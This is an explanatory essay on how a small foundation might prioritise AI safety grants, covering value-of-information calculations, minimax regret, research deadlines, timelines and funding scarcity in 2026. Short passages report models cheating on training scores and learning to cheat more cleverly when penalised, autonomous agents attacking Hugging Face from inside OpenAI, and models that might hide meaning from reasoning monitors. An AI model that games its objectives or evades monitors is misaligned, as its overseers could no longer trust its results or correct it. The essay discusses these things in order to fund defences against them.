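Health agencies have tried these calculations on real research decisions for over twenty years. *A pilot study on the use of decision theory* (Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues, 2004) examines whether analysts could produce the estimates in time to inform the research priorities of Britain's National Health Service, and what resources they would need. *A pilot study of value of information analysis to support research recommendations* (Claxton, Eggington and Ginnelly, 2005) reports on a similar pilot for NICE, which advises the health service on treatments. In the United States, *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* describes a pilot for proposed cancer trials.

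A typical analysis calculates the value of perfect information for one patient and multiplies it by the number of patients the decision affects. *Does directly administered antiretroviral therapy represent good value for money* does this for a programme in which people with HIV take their medicine under supervision. About 24.4 million people in sub-Saharan Africa had HIV, 37% of them were on treatment, and about 17.4% of those on treatment were at high risk of missing doses, which gives roughly 1.6 million patients. If the total value is greater than the cost of a study, the study is worth considering. For an AI safety test, the nearest equivalent to the number of patients is the number of developers who face the same choice. A test worth 6.4 units to one developer is worth 32 to five, if all five would act on it.

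The method has spread slowly. By 2015, large funders in Britain and the United States were using it more, but *Quantitative benefit–harm assessment for setting research priorities* described subjective methods as still the most common. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, complained that funders showed remarkably little recognition of the need to formally assess whether research was worth its cost.

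The calculation is difficult partly because analysts need a model of the whole treatment decision before they can value a single study. *Investing in new technology* identified the need to take account of all current knowledge as the main barrier. Many analyses also calculate only the value of perfect information. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies*, a 2026 review, found none that valued a study of a particular design, and called for more attention to what such studies cost. A funder who knows only the value of perfect information knows the most that research could be worth, but not whether a particular proposal is worth its cost.

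*Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2*, also from 2026, uses a simpler method to help teams decide which ways of recruiting trial participants need further study. It encourages more research on a strategy if the research could yield at least 4.71 extra recruits per 1,000 participants. That threshold is the median across current strategies, so about half of them pass even if none of the research is worth the money. The threshold can still show which studies are relatively valuable.

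### When the probabilities are invented

Nobody measured the 20% chance of danger in the example, and nobody can measure the chance of most catastrophic AI risks. Critics may reasonably say that a calculation built on such a number only makes a guess look rigorous. But the developer still has to choose. Releasing the agent without a safeguard makes sense only if the chance of danger is below 30%, because the safeguard costs 30% as much as the harm would. People who can't say whether the chance is 5% or 15% may still agree that it is below 30%.

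*Sensitivity analysis* repeats the calculation with different inputs to see whether the answer changes.

| Chance of danger | Value of perfect information | Value of the 80% test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.4 | 0 |
| 10% | 7 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 14 | 6.4 |
| 30% | 21 | 12.6 |
| 50% | 15 | 5 |
| 70% | 9 | 0 |

Both kinds of information are worth most at 30%, where the developer has no reason to prefer either choice. The test has some value between about 10% and 63%. If it costs 2 units and all the experts put the danger between 15% and 50%, the foundation can fund it without settling their disagreement. If their estimates run from 1% to 40%, the foundation can use the analysis to see what they disagree about, but not to decide what to do.

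For cases like that, researchers at the RAND Corporation developed *robust decision making*. Analysts test each plan under many combinations of assumptions, find the conditions in which it does badly, and look for a plan that does tolerably well under nearly all the combinations. One rule for choosing among plans is *minimax regret*. Regret is a plan's loss minus the smallest loss possible in the same situation, and the rule selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies this rule to climate policies across 100 versions of an economic model.

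In the example, a developer who acts on the test loses an average of 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 44 if the danger is real, and 0.2 × 30 = 6 from false alarms if it isn't.

| Plan | Loss if danger is real | Loss if not | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safeguard | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Safeguard | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Act on the test | 44 | 6 | 14 |

The smallest possible loss is 30 if the danger is real and 0 if it isn't, so acting on the test has a largest regret of 14, the lowest of any option. The test is therefore worth up to 16 units to the developer, whether the chance of danger is 20% or 2%. Under the expected-loss calculation, the same test was worth nothing at 2%. A more cautious rule, based only on the worst loss, would favor the safeguard, whose worst loss is 30, compared with 44 for acting on the test. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes minimax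 regret as the less conservative of the two rules.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies minimax regret to an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator has to fix the division before learning which of 13 descriptions of safety research is true. Regret is how much higher the chance of catastrophe is than it would be if the regulator had known the true description. In one central case, the worst regret is 5.90 percentage points. Learning whether safety research also advances capabilities would cut this to zero, but learning whether safety research is unproductive would leave it at 5.90. This is because the side effect on capabilities changes which divisions are feasible, whereas low productivity barely changes which feasible division is best.

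Productivity matters more in Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), where the regulator promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling. The regulator has to keep that promise even at the lowest productivity it can't rule out, so better evidence makes the promise easier to keep. Knowing how productive safety research is can therefore be worth a lot for one policy and almost nothing for another.

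Minimax regret avoids putting a probability on the danger, but someone still has to choose which possibilities to include. If the developer adds the possibility that the harm would be 1,000 units, the largest regret from acting on the test rises from 14 to 194, and always installing the safeguard becomes the best plan. This happens whether the chance of such a harm is one in three or one in a million. Gan's result has the same weakness because it depends on the 13 descriptions, and safety research isn't extremely unproductive in any of them.

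Adding a plan that the developer would reject can also change which plan is best. Suppose a supplier offers another safeguard for 60 units and will refund the whole price if the danger proves real. The developer wouldn't buy it, because its largest regret is 60. But the offer lowers the smallest possible loss to 0 if the danger is real, which raises the largest regret from acting on the test to 44. The ordinary safeguard, whose largest regret is still 30, is now the best plan.

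## Allowing for deadlines

A cheaper safeguard helps nobody if it is ready a year after the agent has done its damage. The *deadline* for a research project is the uncertain date after which its result would come too late to affect the outcome that the funder had in mind. The basic calculation is

expected value = value if in time × probability that the deadline falls after completion and adoption

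Suppose projects A and B cost the same. A takes one year and is worth 30 units if it is in time, while B takes four years and is worth 100. The foundation sees a 0.8 chance that the deadline is more than one year away and a 0.2 chance that it is more than four years away, so

- A scores 30 × 0.8 = 24
- B scores 100 × 0.2 = 20

A is the better choice, although B would do more than three times as much good if both were in time. The time allowed for each must include adoption. If developers need six months to build a finished method into their products, the foundation should use the chance of being in time after 18 months for A and after four and a half years for B.

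The four-year probability is harder to estimate, and it can decide the ranking. The foundation's figures imply a 20% chance that the deadline arrives in the first year and about 37% in each year after that. A forecaster who puts it at 20% every year would give A the same chance as the foundation does, but would give B a chance of 0.8⁴, or 0.41. B would then score 41, and the forecaster would fund a different project from the foundation.

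B also scores higher if its team can deliver part of the result early. If the team could produce 20 units of value after one year and the other 80 at the end, B would score 20 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.2 = 32. Before rejecting a long project, the foundation should ask whether the team can split it into stages.

Different risks have different deadlines. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* contrasts asteroids, whose risk is spread roughly evenly over time, with climate change, whose effects are likely to be moderate at first but could become large. The likely cause of a disaster can also depend on when it happens. If climate change has large impacts within ten years, the likely cause is an unforeseen feedback effect rather than accumulated warming from industry, so someone preparing for an early disaster would study different things from someone preparing for a later one.

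Research on filtering the training data of an open-weight model has to be ready before the developer trains that model. A test of a chatbot's refusals in Swahili has no single deadline, because it helps for as long as people use the chatbot in Swahili. For recurring harms, the funder can replace the probability with the share of the expected harm that is still to come when developers start using the result.

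### How a slowdown changes the ranking

A slowdown in AI development, like the one heads of AI companies called for in September 2026, would push many of these deadlines back. Suppose it raised A's chance of being in time from 0.8 to 0.95 and B's from 0.2 to 0.35. A would then score 28.5 and B 35, which reverses their order.

The foundation doesn't know whether a slowdown will happen. If the probability is q, A scores 24 + 4.5q and B scores 20 + 15q, so B is ahead when q is above about 38%. A funder who can't estimate q precisely may still be able to judge whether it is above or below 38%.

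Support for a slowdown grew during the autumn. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, to gain time for the security and governance they would need to stop later. Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, mentions several proposals in Congress to slow frontier AI or ban automated AI research. In an October 2026 piece for 80,000 Hours, she argued that Silicon Valley can't slow AI down on its own. If she is right, q depends mostly on governments, and the foundation should probably keep it well below what the companies' statements suggest.

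A slowdown also needs a measure of pace. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has published figures on how its models' perplexity has improved, and has proposed perplexity as that measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A limit on perplexity would miss improvements from other sources, such as the supporting software that GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score depended on heavily.

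Some slowdowns would not postpone the relevant deadline. When OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, it postponed any harm that customers might do with the model. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, so a delayed release gives researchers little extra time to work on containing internal agents unless the company also stops running the model.

### Ord on what to do early

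In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord wrote an essay for the Global Priorities Project about when people should do different kinds of work to reduce existential risk. He assumed that much of the risk lay decades ahead. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and among leading AI researchers it was 2050.

Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. Dangers far in the future are hard to see clearly, so early work may address the wrong problem. Someone could spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe and then find that another risk mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

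Other considerations favour starting early:

- **Course setting:** a movement that is heading in the wrong direction gains more from a correction the sooner it comes.
- **Self-improvement:** people who learn a skill early have more years in which to use it.
- **Growth:** an early hour spent on recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth:** some research has stages that nobody can do at the same time, just as builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth.

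Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most. He concluded that research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. So he wanted more work on growth and direction over the following decade, and more research on specific risks after that.

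One commenter objected that a movement needs something to form around, and that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about research. The commenter also thought that concrete work teaches lessons that planning would not. Ord had partly allowed for this by accepting some early research if it helped to show which risks were credible, or gave the field enough academic standing to grow.

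The advice depends heavily on having 25 to 35 years. If an hour of recruiting grows by 20% a year, it becomes about 95 hours after 25 years but only 1.7 after three. Nearsightedness also weakens as the danger approaches, because the systems researchers can test increasingly resemble the ones they worry about. By Ord's reasoning, a funder who expects the deadline within a few years should put much more into direct research than he recommended in 2014.

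### Cotton-Barratt on early and late scenarios

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compares work for a future in which general-purpose AI arrives "soon", within 20 years, with work for one in which it arrives "later", 20 to 70 years away. He starts from the assumption that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of ten. The chance of solving it then rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work x:

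chance of success = a + b × ln(x)

One more unit of work adds b ÷ x. If the field will do 1,000 researcher-years before an early deadline and 10,000 before a late one, an extra year adds ten times as much to the chance of success in the early case. Cotton-Barratt combines this with two other ratios:

value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (p_S ÷ p_L) × (n_S ÷ n_L) × (r_L ÷ r_S)

Here p is the probability of each scenario, n is how relevant present work would be to it, and r is the total work it will receive before the solution is due. He collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought that scenario much less likely.

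This version of the model assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that the field grows exponentially and a 1% boost today leaves it permanently 1% larger. With logarithmic returns, that boost adds the same amount, b × ln(1.01), whenever the deadline comes. The value of a unit of effort then depends on how much work the problem has already received, because a unit is a bigger percentage of a smaller total. The median researcher thought the later problem had received three times as much work. Since 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, the late scenario came out ahead.

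He expected the truth to lie between the two results and drew only a weak conclusion in favour of more work on early scenarios. The estimates don't support a stronger one, because multiplying the lowest answers for the first model gives about 0.1 and multiplying the highest gives about 150.

The medians are also more than ten years old. A ratio of 0.22 means the early scenario had about an 18% chance and the late one 82%. Someone who now considers them equally likely, and keeps the other inputs, would get 15 from the first model and 3 from the growth model. Both results would favour the early scenario, though a full update would have to change the other inputs too.

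A commenter on Ord's essay pointed out that the first people to work on a problem can make the easy discoveries, but this leaves harder ones for everyone else, and the two effects should cancel out. Likewise, in Cotton-Barratt's first model, only the total work done by the deadline counts. An early scenario has an advantage because its total is small, and a researcher gains nothing extra by working before others.

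A more serious worry is that the logarithm implies every extra researcher-year helps. If a solution needs at least 5,000 researcher-years and only 1,000 are possible before an early deadline, an extra one achieves nothing.

### Cook and Corlouer on how fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, use an S-shaped curve that allows for this. They imagine one funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk, which they put at $4 billion. Each year the funder can spend on research, spend on influence over AI developers, or save. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success rises slowly with preparedness at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The funder tries to maximise

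overall chance of success = sum over all years of (chance that AGI arrives that year × chance of success if it does × discount for other catastrophes)

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks.

Under these inputs, savings grow by 20% a year at first and 8.5% eventually, which favours waiting. But doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research, so spending everything in one late rush would be wasteful. Influence also fades, with a half-life of about 2.8 years, and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. The table gives the best average share of the money to spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

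| Difficulty of success | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

Funders were spending at most about 3% a year at the time, which Cook and Corlouer concluded was probably too slow. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raised the chance of success by 39% (in relative terms) with a 2030 date and medium difficulty, but by less than 2% with a 2050 date and a hard problem.

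A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is close and slower spending if it is far away. The S-curve probably explains this. A funder with little time has to reach the steep part of the curve immediately or not at all, while one with decades can save until it has enough money to get there.

This also means that the most likely date for AGI isn't always the one to plan for. In some runs, the model's best plan was to save for a late arrival even though AGI would probably come early, because the early cases were close to hopeless. In others, it was to spend quickly even though AGI would probably come late, because influence would soon become too expensive. Cook and Corlouer found that saving was only occasionally the better choice when AGI was likely to be near.

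They also considered a "fire alarm", a clear sign that AGI is about to arrive, after which the funder can spend on last-minute work. If the alarm came six months ahead and the funder could then spend 10% of the money, the chance of success was 36% higher than without an alarm. With a year's warning and 20% of the money, it was 56% higher. But the alarm has to be recognisable, and in 2026 people disagreed about whether Anthropic's faster progress was one.

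The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". He and Corlouer think its biggest weakness is that it handles research by outsiders poorly. The model also treats the date of AGI as fixed, so it can't value a grant that might cause a slowdown.

The savings were less safe than the model assumed. More than half of the $32.3 billion that Cook counted as available to the wider movement was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed less than three weeks after the report came out.

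The model has a further problem for a $10 million foundation, which doesn't control total spending. The foundation may do more good by keeping some money for later if larger funders are already spending quickly, or by spending now if they are all saving. The larger funders may also change their schedules in response to what it does.

### For and against planning for short timelines

If AI becomes dangerous in 2027, only people who can start now will have a chance to help. Someone still training can help only if the danger comes later. Rodriguez makes this argument to people who have been waiting for the right moment to change careers. She thinks AI companies could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, though she admits there might be more time.

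There may also be a social bias against working on unlikely early scenarios. Cotton-Barratt noted that people hate to look silly, and that most of this work will look like a waste of time once the date has passed. If that puts researchers off, these scenarios will get less work than they should.

However, everyone who plans for the nearest date gives up the same longer projects. In the example, A beats B by 24 to 20, but only for the next grant. If a hundred funders run the same calculation and choose one-year projects, the last of those projects will add very little, and nobody will have started B, which had a 20% chance of being in time. If the funders repeat this every year, they may find in 2031 that they had time for a four-year project but never began one.

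In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) argues that the deadline may keep receding. He compares talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise in pitch forever, and suggests that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 feels basically like June 2025. Setting a date for reconsidering is useful because it makes it harder to move the deadline back unnoticed. But after the agent attacks of 2026, it already looks less likely that 2028 will feel like June 2025.

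In *AI #194*, Zvi thinks there is a real chance of passing a point of no return in 2027, but also that many people have revised their forecasts too far. He wants readers to prepare both for a wild 2027 and for a 2029 that looks mostly normal. He points out that events will come later than a good forecaster's median date half the time, so a quiet 2027 would be only weak evidence against the people who were worried.

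In *Broad Timelines*, Ord reaches a related conclusion from the lack of evidence about dates. He argues that taking this uncertainty seriously matters for individual choices, and even more for the community's joint portfolio. One researcher can reasonably plan only for 2027 if others are planning for 2032. So the foundation should find out what other funders already support before it decides between A and B.

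### Research that AI systems may soon do

A project can also lose its value because machines will soon do the same work cheaply. *Which questions can't we punt*, a post from the research organisation Forethought, applies this idea to AI strategy, the study of how society should handle the arrival of advanced AI. It guesses that AI will make the world's capacity for such research 100 times larger in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Human work on a question that can wait until then may be worth very little. Researchers should therefore concentrate on decisions that people have to make sooner, such as how to repair the checks on political power that AI will weaken, and leave most questions about space governance for later.

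A commenter replied that a 50% chance that AI will do more than 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer cuts the value of a human's work on it now by about half. A 90% chance cuts it to a tenth. With logarithmic returns, the field should still do half or a tenth as much work on such questions as on equally important ones that can't wait. Some projects are more than twice as good as others, so a 50% chance wouldn't rule out an excellent one.

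The main dispute is over how high the chance can go. The commenter doubted that it would often exceed 90%, since outsiders might not have access to the best systems, the answer might be needed sooner than expected, or AI might get better at engineering long before it gets better at philosophy. The reply was that if technology changes enough, more than 90% could be a safe bet for some questions. Both sides agreed that people should do at least some early work on most topics.

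Some preparation can't wait, even if AI systems do the analysis. Another commenter gave the example of monitoring and defences against biological threats, which have lead times that better analysis won't remove. The same applies to a foundation's negotiations for access to a developer's incident records.

Machines also change which human skills are scarce. Suppose a team of ten researchers has 500 working weeks a year, and each project needs nine weeks of experiments and one week of judging the results. The team finishes 50 projects a year. If machines did all the experiments almost for free, the team could judge 500. Tools that speed up judging would then be more valuable than tools that speed up experiments, the reverse of the situation before.

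| Improvement | Projects a year with human experiments | Projects a year with machine experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 | 500 |
| Experiments take half as long | 91 | 500 |
| Judging takes half as long | 53 | 1,000 |

Faster experiments used to be worth far more than faster judging, but now they are worth nothing. Other work that machines will soon do cheaply, such as writing test code or repeating an experiment on ten more models, also loses value. A new testing tool could be obsolete before a team with a grant to build it has finished, while a grant for ways to check machine-written research becomes more useful.

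Choosing the questions should also become more valuable, because 500 good answers to unimportant questions prevent no harm. But people may not be better at every part of that job, since the experts in Wen and colleagues' test did no better than chance at picking the better research idea. People may contribute more by deciding which harms matter and what would count as solving the problem than by guessing which method will succeed.

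All of this assumes a week of judging is enough to tell whether a result is right. Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. An automated researcher that cheats like this might produce a monitor that passes the team's test but misses real attacks. If reviewers need ten weeks to be sure of each result, the team is back to 50 projects a year.

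It is also unclear whether the speed-up in AI research extends to safety. METR's estimate for Anthropic concerned capabilities, and Zvi reported in November that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Leaving safety questions to AI systems works only if they become good at those questions before other AI systems become dangerous, and faster progress on benchmarks is poor evidence that they will.

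Research on how to check AI systems has to be ready when people start relying on automated results, so it has an earlier deadline than most of the work those systems might take over. AI systems can help with this research, but if people can't check that help independently, they are trusting the same systems whose trustworthiness is in question.

### Projects overtaken by events

In October 2026, Rob Wiblin published advice through 80,000 Hours for AI company staff whose projects may have become obsolete. He asked them to reassess whether their current project was their best opportunity to delay recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, or to keep it from going badly. If it wasn't, he advised them to move immediately.

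The deadline formula supports the reassessment, but it applies to the time a project still needs, not its total length. Suppose a team is three years into project B and has one year left. If B's result is worth 100 units and the chance that the deadline is more than a year away is still 0.8, finishing B has an expected value of 80 units, against 24 for starting A, so the team should stay with B. If new models have meanwhile made most of B's result useless, so that it is worth only 20 units, the expected value of finishing B falls to 16 and the team should switch to A.

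Switching topics also takes time. A researcher who needs six months to become productive on a new topic, and switches whenever forecasts change, could spend 2027 preparing for three different projects. Wiblin's advice is most convincing for people who can change tasks within days. Many company staff probably can, because they already have access to the models and know the colleagues who would use their results. Before asking a university team with students halfway through their theses to switch, the foundation should account for the months the team would lose.

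## Turning a ranking into a budget

Even if the foundation is right to rank containment tests first, giving them all the money would usually be a mistake. The first million dollars pays for the strongest team and the most obvious tests, but by the tenth million the foundation is paying for weaker teams and less useful tests. Economists call this *diminishing returns*.

In this example, x million dollars spent on containment yields 3√x units of value, and y million spent on monitoring yields 2√y. The foundation has $13 million instead of $10 million to keep the numbers round. The last column shows the result if the foundation has the two areas reversed and monitoring is actually better.

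| Containment | Monitoring | Value if the estimates are right | Value if they are swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $13 million | nothing | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| $9 million | $4 million | 13 | 12 |
| $6.5 million | $6.5 million | 12.7 | 12.7 |

If the estimates are right, no split does better than $9 million for containment and $4 million for monitoring. This follows from the rule of *equal marginal returns*, which is to move money to the area where the next dollar does more good until it would do equal good in both. Extra money adds value at a rate of 3 ÷ (2√x) per million in containment and 1 ÷ √y per million in monitoring. At 9 and 4, both rates are 0.5.

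An even split loses only 2% of the value, so the foundation doesn't need precise estimates to get most of the benefit of spreading its money. It loses far more by putting all its money into an area it has overrated.

The best split also depends on what other funders have already spent. If they have put $16 million into containment and nothing into monitoring, the foundation's $13 million brings the total to $29 million, and the best overall division is about $20 million for containment and $9 million for monitoring. The foundation should then give containment only about $4 million of its $13 million, although containment still has the higher multiplier.

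With real proposals, the foundation can follow the rule by setting one bar for the whole list, such as 0.5 units per million dollars, and funding every proposal that clears it. The bar works badly for large projects that achieve nothing below a minimum size. For those, the foundation has to compare sets of grants it could afford.

Returns can even turn negative. Leicht worries in *The Flood* that new donors to American AI policy will pour money into a few advocacy organisations, which would overextend themselves and provoke a backlash.

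### Projects that fail together

The foundation is considering funding two monitors that both read a model's written reasoning. There is a 50% chance that this reasoning stays readable and honest. If it does, each monitor has an 80% chance of working, independently of the other, so each has a 40% chance overall. The foundation could instead fund one of these monitors and a project that restricts agents' network access. That project also has a 40% chance of working, but it doesn't depend on the reasoning staying readable and honest.

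| | Two reasoning monitors | One monitor, one network project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one works | 48% | 64% |
| Both work | 32% | 16% |
| Expected number of successes | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If one working safeguard is enough, the mixed pair is better. If the two safeguards protect different products and their benefits add up, the pairs are equally good on average. If each safeguard is useless without the other, the pair that shares an assumption is better.

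Scoring projects one at a time hides the overlap between them. If the foundation has already funded one reasoning monitor, funding a second raises the chance of having a working safeguard only from 40% to 48%. An unrelated project would raise it more if its own chance of success were above about 13%, a third of the second monitor's 40%.

To find shared assumptions, the foundation can ask all applicants what discovery would make their project useless. It can also pay someone to test an assumption. A study of whether models hide meaning in their written reasoning would be useful even if it found that they do, because the foundation could then stop paying for monitors that read that reasoning.

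### Small bets before large ones

Small grants can show which options deserve large ones. Suppose the foundation has $4.5 million left. A proven line of work yields 2 units per million dollars, or 9 units for the whole sum. A new method costs $4 million and has a 20% chance of yielding 30 units, and otherwise yields nothing. Funding the new method outright yields an expected 6 units, and spending the remaining $0.5 million on the proven work adds 1.

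Now suppose a $0.5 million pilot would show whether the method works. The foundation could run the pilot, then put the remaining $4 million into the method if it works and into the proven work if it doesn't. This plan is worth 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 8 = 12.4 units, more than either of the others. It needs time for the pilot and a funder willing to drop the method after a bad result.

*Our grantmaking process*, from a fund that compares its approach to venture capital, includes information value and "hits-based giving" among its considerations. Hits-based giving means accepting a high risk of failure for the chance of a few very large successes. A funder who makes three such grants, each with an independent 10% chance of success, has a 27% chance of at least one hit. With ten grants, the chance is 65%. A small foundation can still reasonably make three, since it matters little whether the hit comes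 from its own grants or another funder's.

### Worldviews and timelines

A pilot won't settle a disagreement about which harms matter. Some funders handle such disagreements through *worldview diversification*, which means dividing the budget among different sets of basic assumptions and choosing the best grants under each.

Suppose the foundation gives a 10% chance to the view that only preventing extinction matters, and that this work is worth 1,000 units per million dollars. It gives a 90% chance to the view that only reducing present harms matters, at 10 units per million. The expected values are 100 and 9 units per million, so a funder who maximises expected value would spend everything on preventing extinction unless the returns to that work fell more than tenfold. A funder who splits $10 million in proportion to the probabilities would spend $1 million on preventing extinction and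 $9 million on reducing present harms.

Dividing the budget is attractive because the 1,000 is probably the least reliable number in the calculation, and following the averages puts the whole budget behind whichever view has the highest stakes. With constant returns, though, a funder who believes the numbers would get 181 units from dividing the budget and 1,000 from concentrating it.

Some grantmakers deliberately concentrate their funding. *my grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* sets out a plan to fund only projects that might delay or avert unaligned superintelligence, because its author thinks such a system would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe. The field can still be diversified if other funders support projects based on other views.

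We can also use the square-root model to divide money between timelines. In the earlier deadline example, the one-year project scored 24 and the four-year project 20. If we use those scores as the multipliers for short and long projects, the best way to divide $10 million is in the ratio 24² to 20², or about $5.9 million for short projects and $4.1 million for long ones.

Diversification can also become an excuse for funding weak work. Once a worldview has its own share of the budget, staff may feel they have to spend it even in a year without good proposals, and applicants can describe almost any project as insurance. The foundation can treat the shares as upper limits and save what it doesn't spend. It can also ask people who hold the worldview whether a project is good by their standards, since a theory project that theorists think is poor doesn't insure against much.

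### How AI safety funders choose

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical work in 21 areas, and more if the applications were good enough. The funder marked its preferences among these areas but did not announce a sum for each. It starred eight, including tests of systems for constraining AI and experiments on models that pretend to be aligned. It marked three as having a "high bar": more transparent model designs, conceptual work on AI risk, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

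Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew and was not a list of the most important areas. It said it wanted to make near-human-level agents safe and to find methods that would still work on superintelligent systems. The high bar for new approaches to superintelligence probably shifted funding towards the first goal.

Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving and now puts more effort into creating organisations. Its *Project Tailwind* is a 2026 call for people to found AI safety initiatives that address basic problems "that no one owns". Promising candidates submit their track record, capabilities and plans, and the strongest can go straight to a short pitch meeting. To save time, Coefficient Giving automatically filters out proposals that don't directly concern catastrophic AI risks, and it doesn't promise everyone a reply.

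It can also move quickly outside such calls. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes an initial $10 million grant to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Staff approved it 12 days after their first conversation with him. A decision that fast has to rest largely on the founder's record.

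Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) is a closer model for our foundation. It has about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. The first application should take less than an hour.

| Call | Size of grants | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | $50,000 to $5 million | First reply in two weeks, decision in about two months |
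| Project Tailwind, 2026 | Up to $2 million to develop an idea, up to $20 million to build an organisation | Decision soon after the pitch meeting |
| Astralis Foundation, 2026 | Mostly $100,000 to $2 million | First reply in four weeks, decision within eight |

Smaller funders can be faster still. Manifund, a platform where individual "regrantors" make their own decisions, can complete a grant in days, according to *ai safety funder bulletin*.

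The Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in temporary recommenders. One of them, Zvi (2025), writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he spent well over the required hours on each of his last two rounds but still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. In 2021 he struggled to find worthy applicants, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support.

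Zvi gave low priority to programmes that train new researchers, partly because he expected others to favour them. This works if others do favour them, but if two recommenders make the same guess, a good programme could get no funding. He also objects to judging a grant only by what one more dollar would do. If funders step in only when a key project would otherwise collapse, organisations do better by leaving their best work unfunded than by protecting it.

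### What was scarce in late 2026

Money was becoming less of a constraint, at least for the largest funders. In May, lukeprog (*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, 2026) expected Coefficient Giving to direct around $1 billion to AI grants during the year. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November (Zvi, *AI #195*), which should let more of its staff donate.

But few people were available to choose the grants. Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that there were perhaps 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. lukeprog, who works at Coefficient Giving, thought that a new hire there would direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

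Several readers of the post were unconvinced. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He asked why Coefficient Giving needed more staff when the fund's temporary recommenders could direct millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. lukeprog replied that some organisations want money from other funders, some would spend more money on work below Coefficient Giving's bar, and some are waiting for its staff to review them.

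Another reader, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that the field had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker, which he considered a light load. A Coefficient Giving employee answered that the ratio leaves out people who would join the field if someone funded them. Abramovitch was not persuaded, and suggested that if good projects are scarcer than money, some grantmakers should leave to run projects themselves.

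Good founders also seem scarce. *help us find founders for new ai safety projects* reports that Coefficient Giving and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they want to support. Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, had earlier expressed surprise that so few excellent technical projects were ready to fund.

The scarce input determines how a funder should rank its options. Here are three invented grants.

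| Grant | Value | Money | Staff time | Value per $1 million | Value per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expand a proven team | 20 | $5 million | 2 weeks | 4 | 10 |
| Create a new organisation | 30 | $3 million | 15 weeks | 10 | 2 |
| Fund one independent researcher | 1.5 | $0.1 million | 1 week | 15 | 1.5 |

A funder short of money should start at the bottom of the table, and one short of staff should start at the top. Coefficient Giving has nevertheless moved staff towards creating organisations, and even closed an open call to do so. In the example, that makes sense only if the new organisation is worth more than 150 units, since the same 15 weeks could go to expanding proven teams. (This assumes enough proven teams have room to grow.)

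Our foundation has two staff and $10 million to give over two years, so each person has only $2.5 million a year to give away, compared with $30 million or more for a new hire at Coefficient Giving. Our staff therefore have time for small grants that take a lot of work. The foundation may also want to act soon, because *we need unhobbled donors* argues that new money will arrive slowly and unevenly, and that small donors should start neglected projects before it does.

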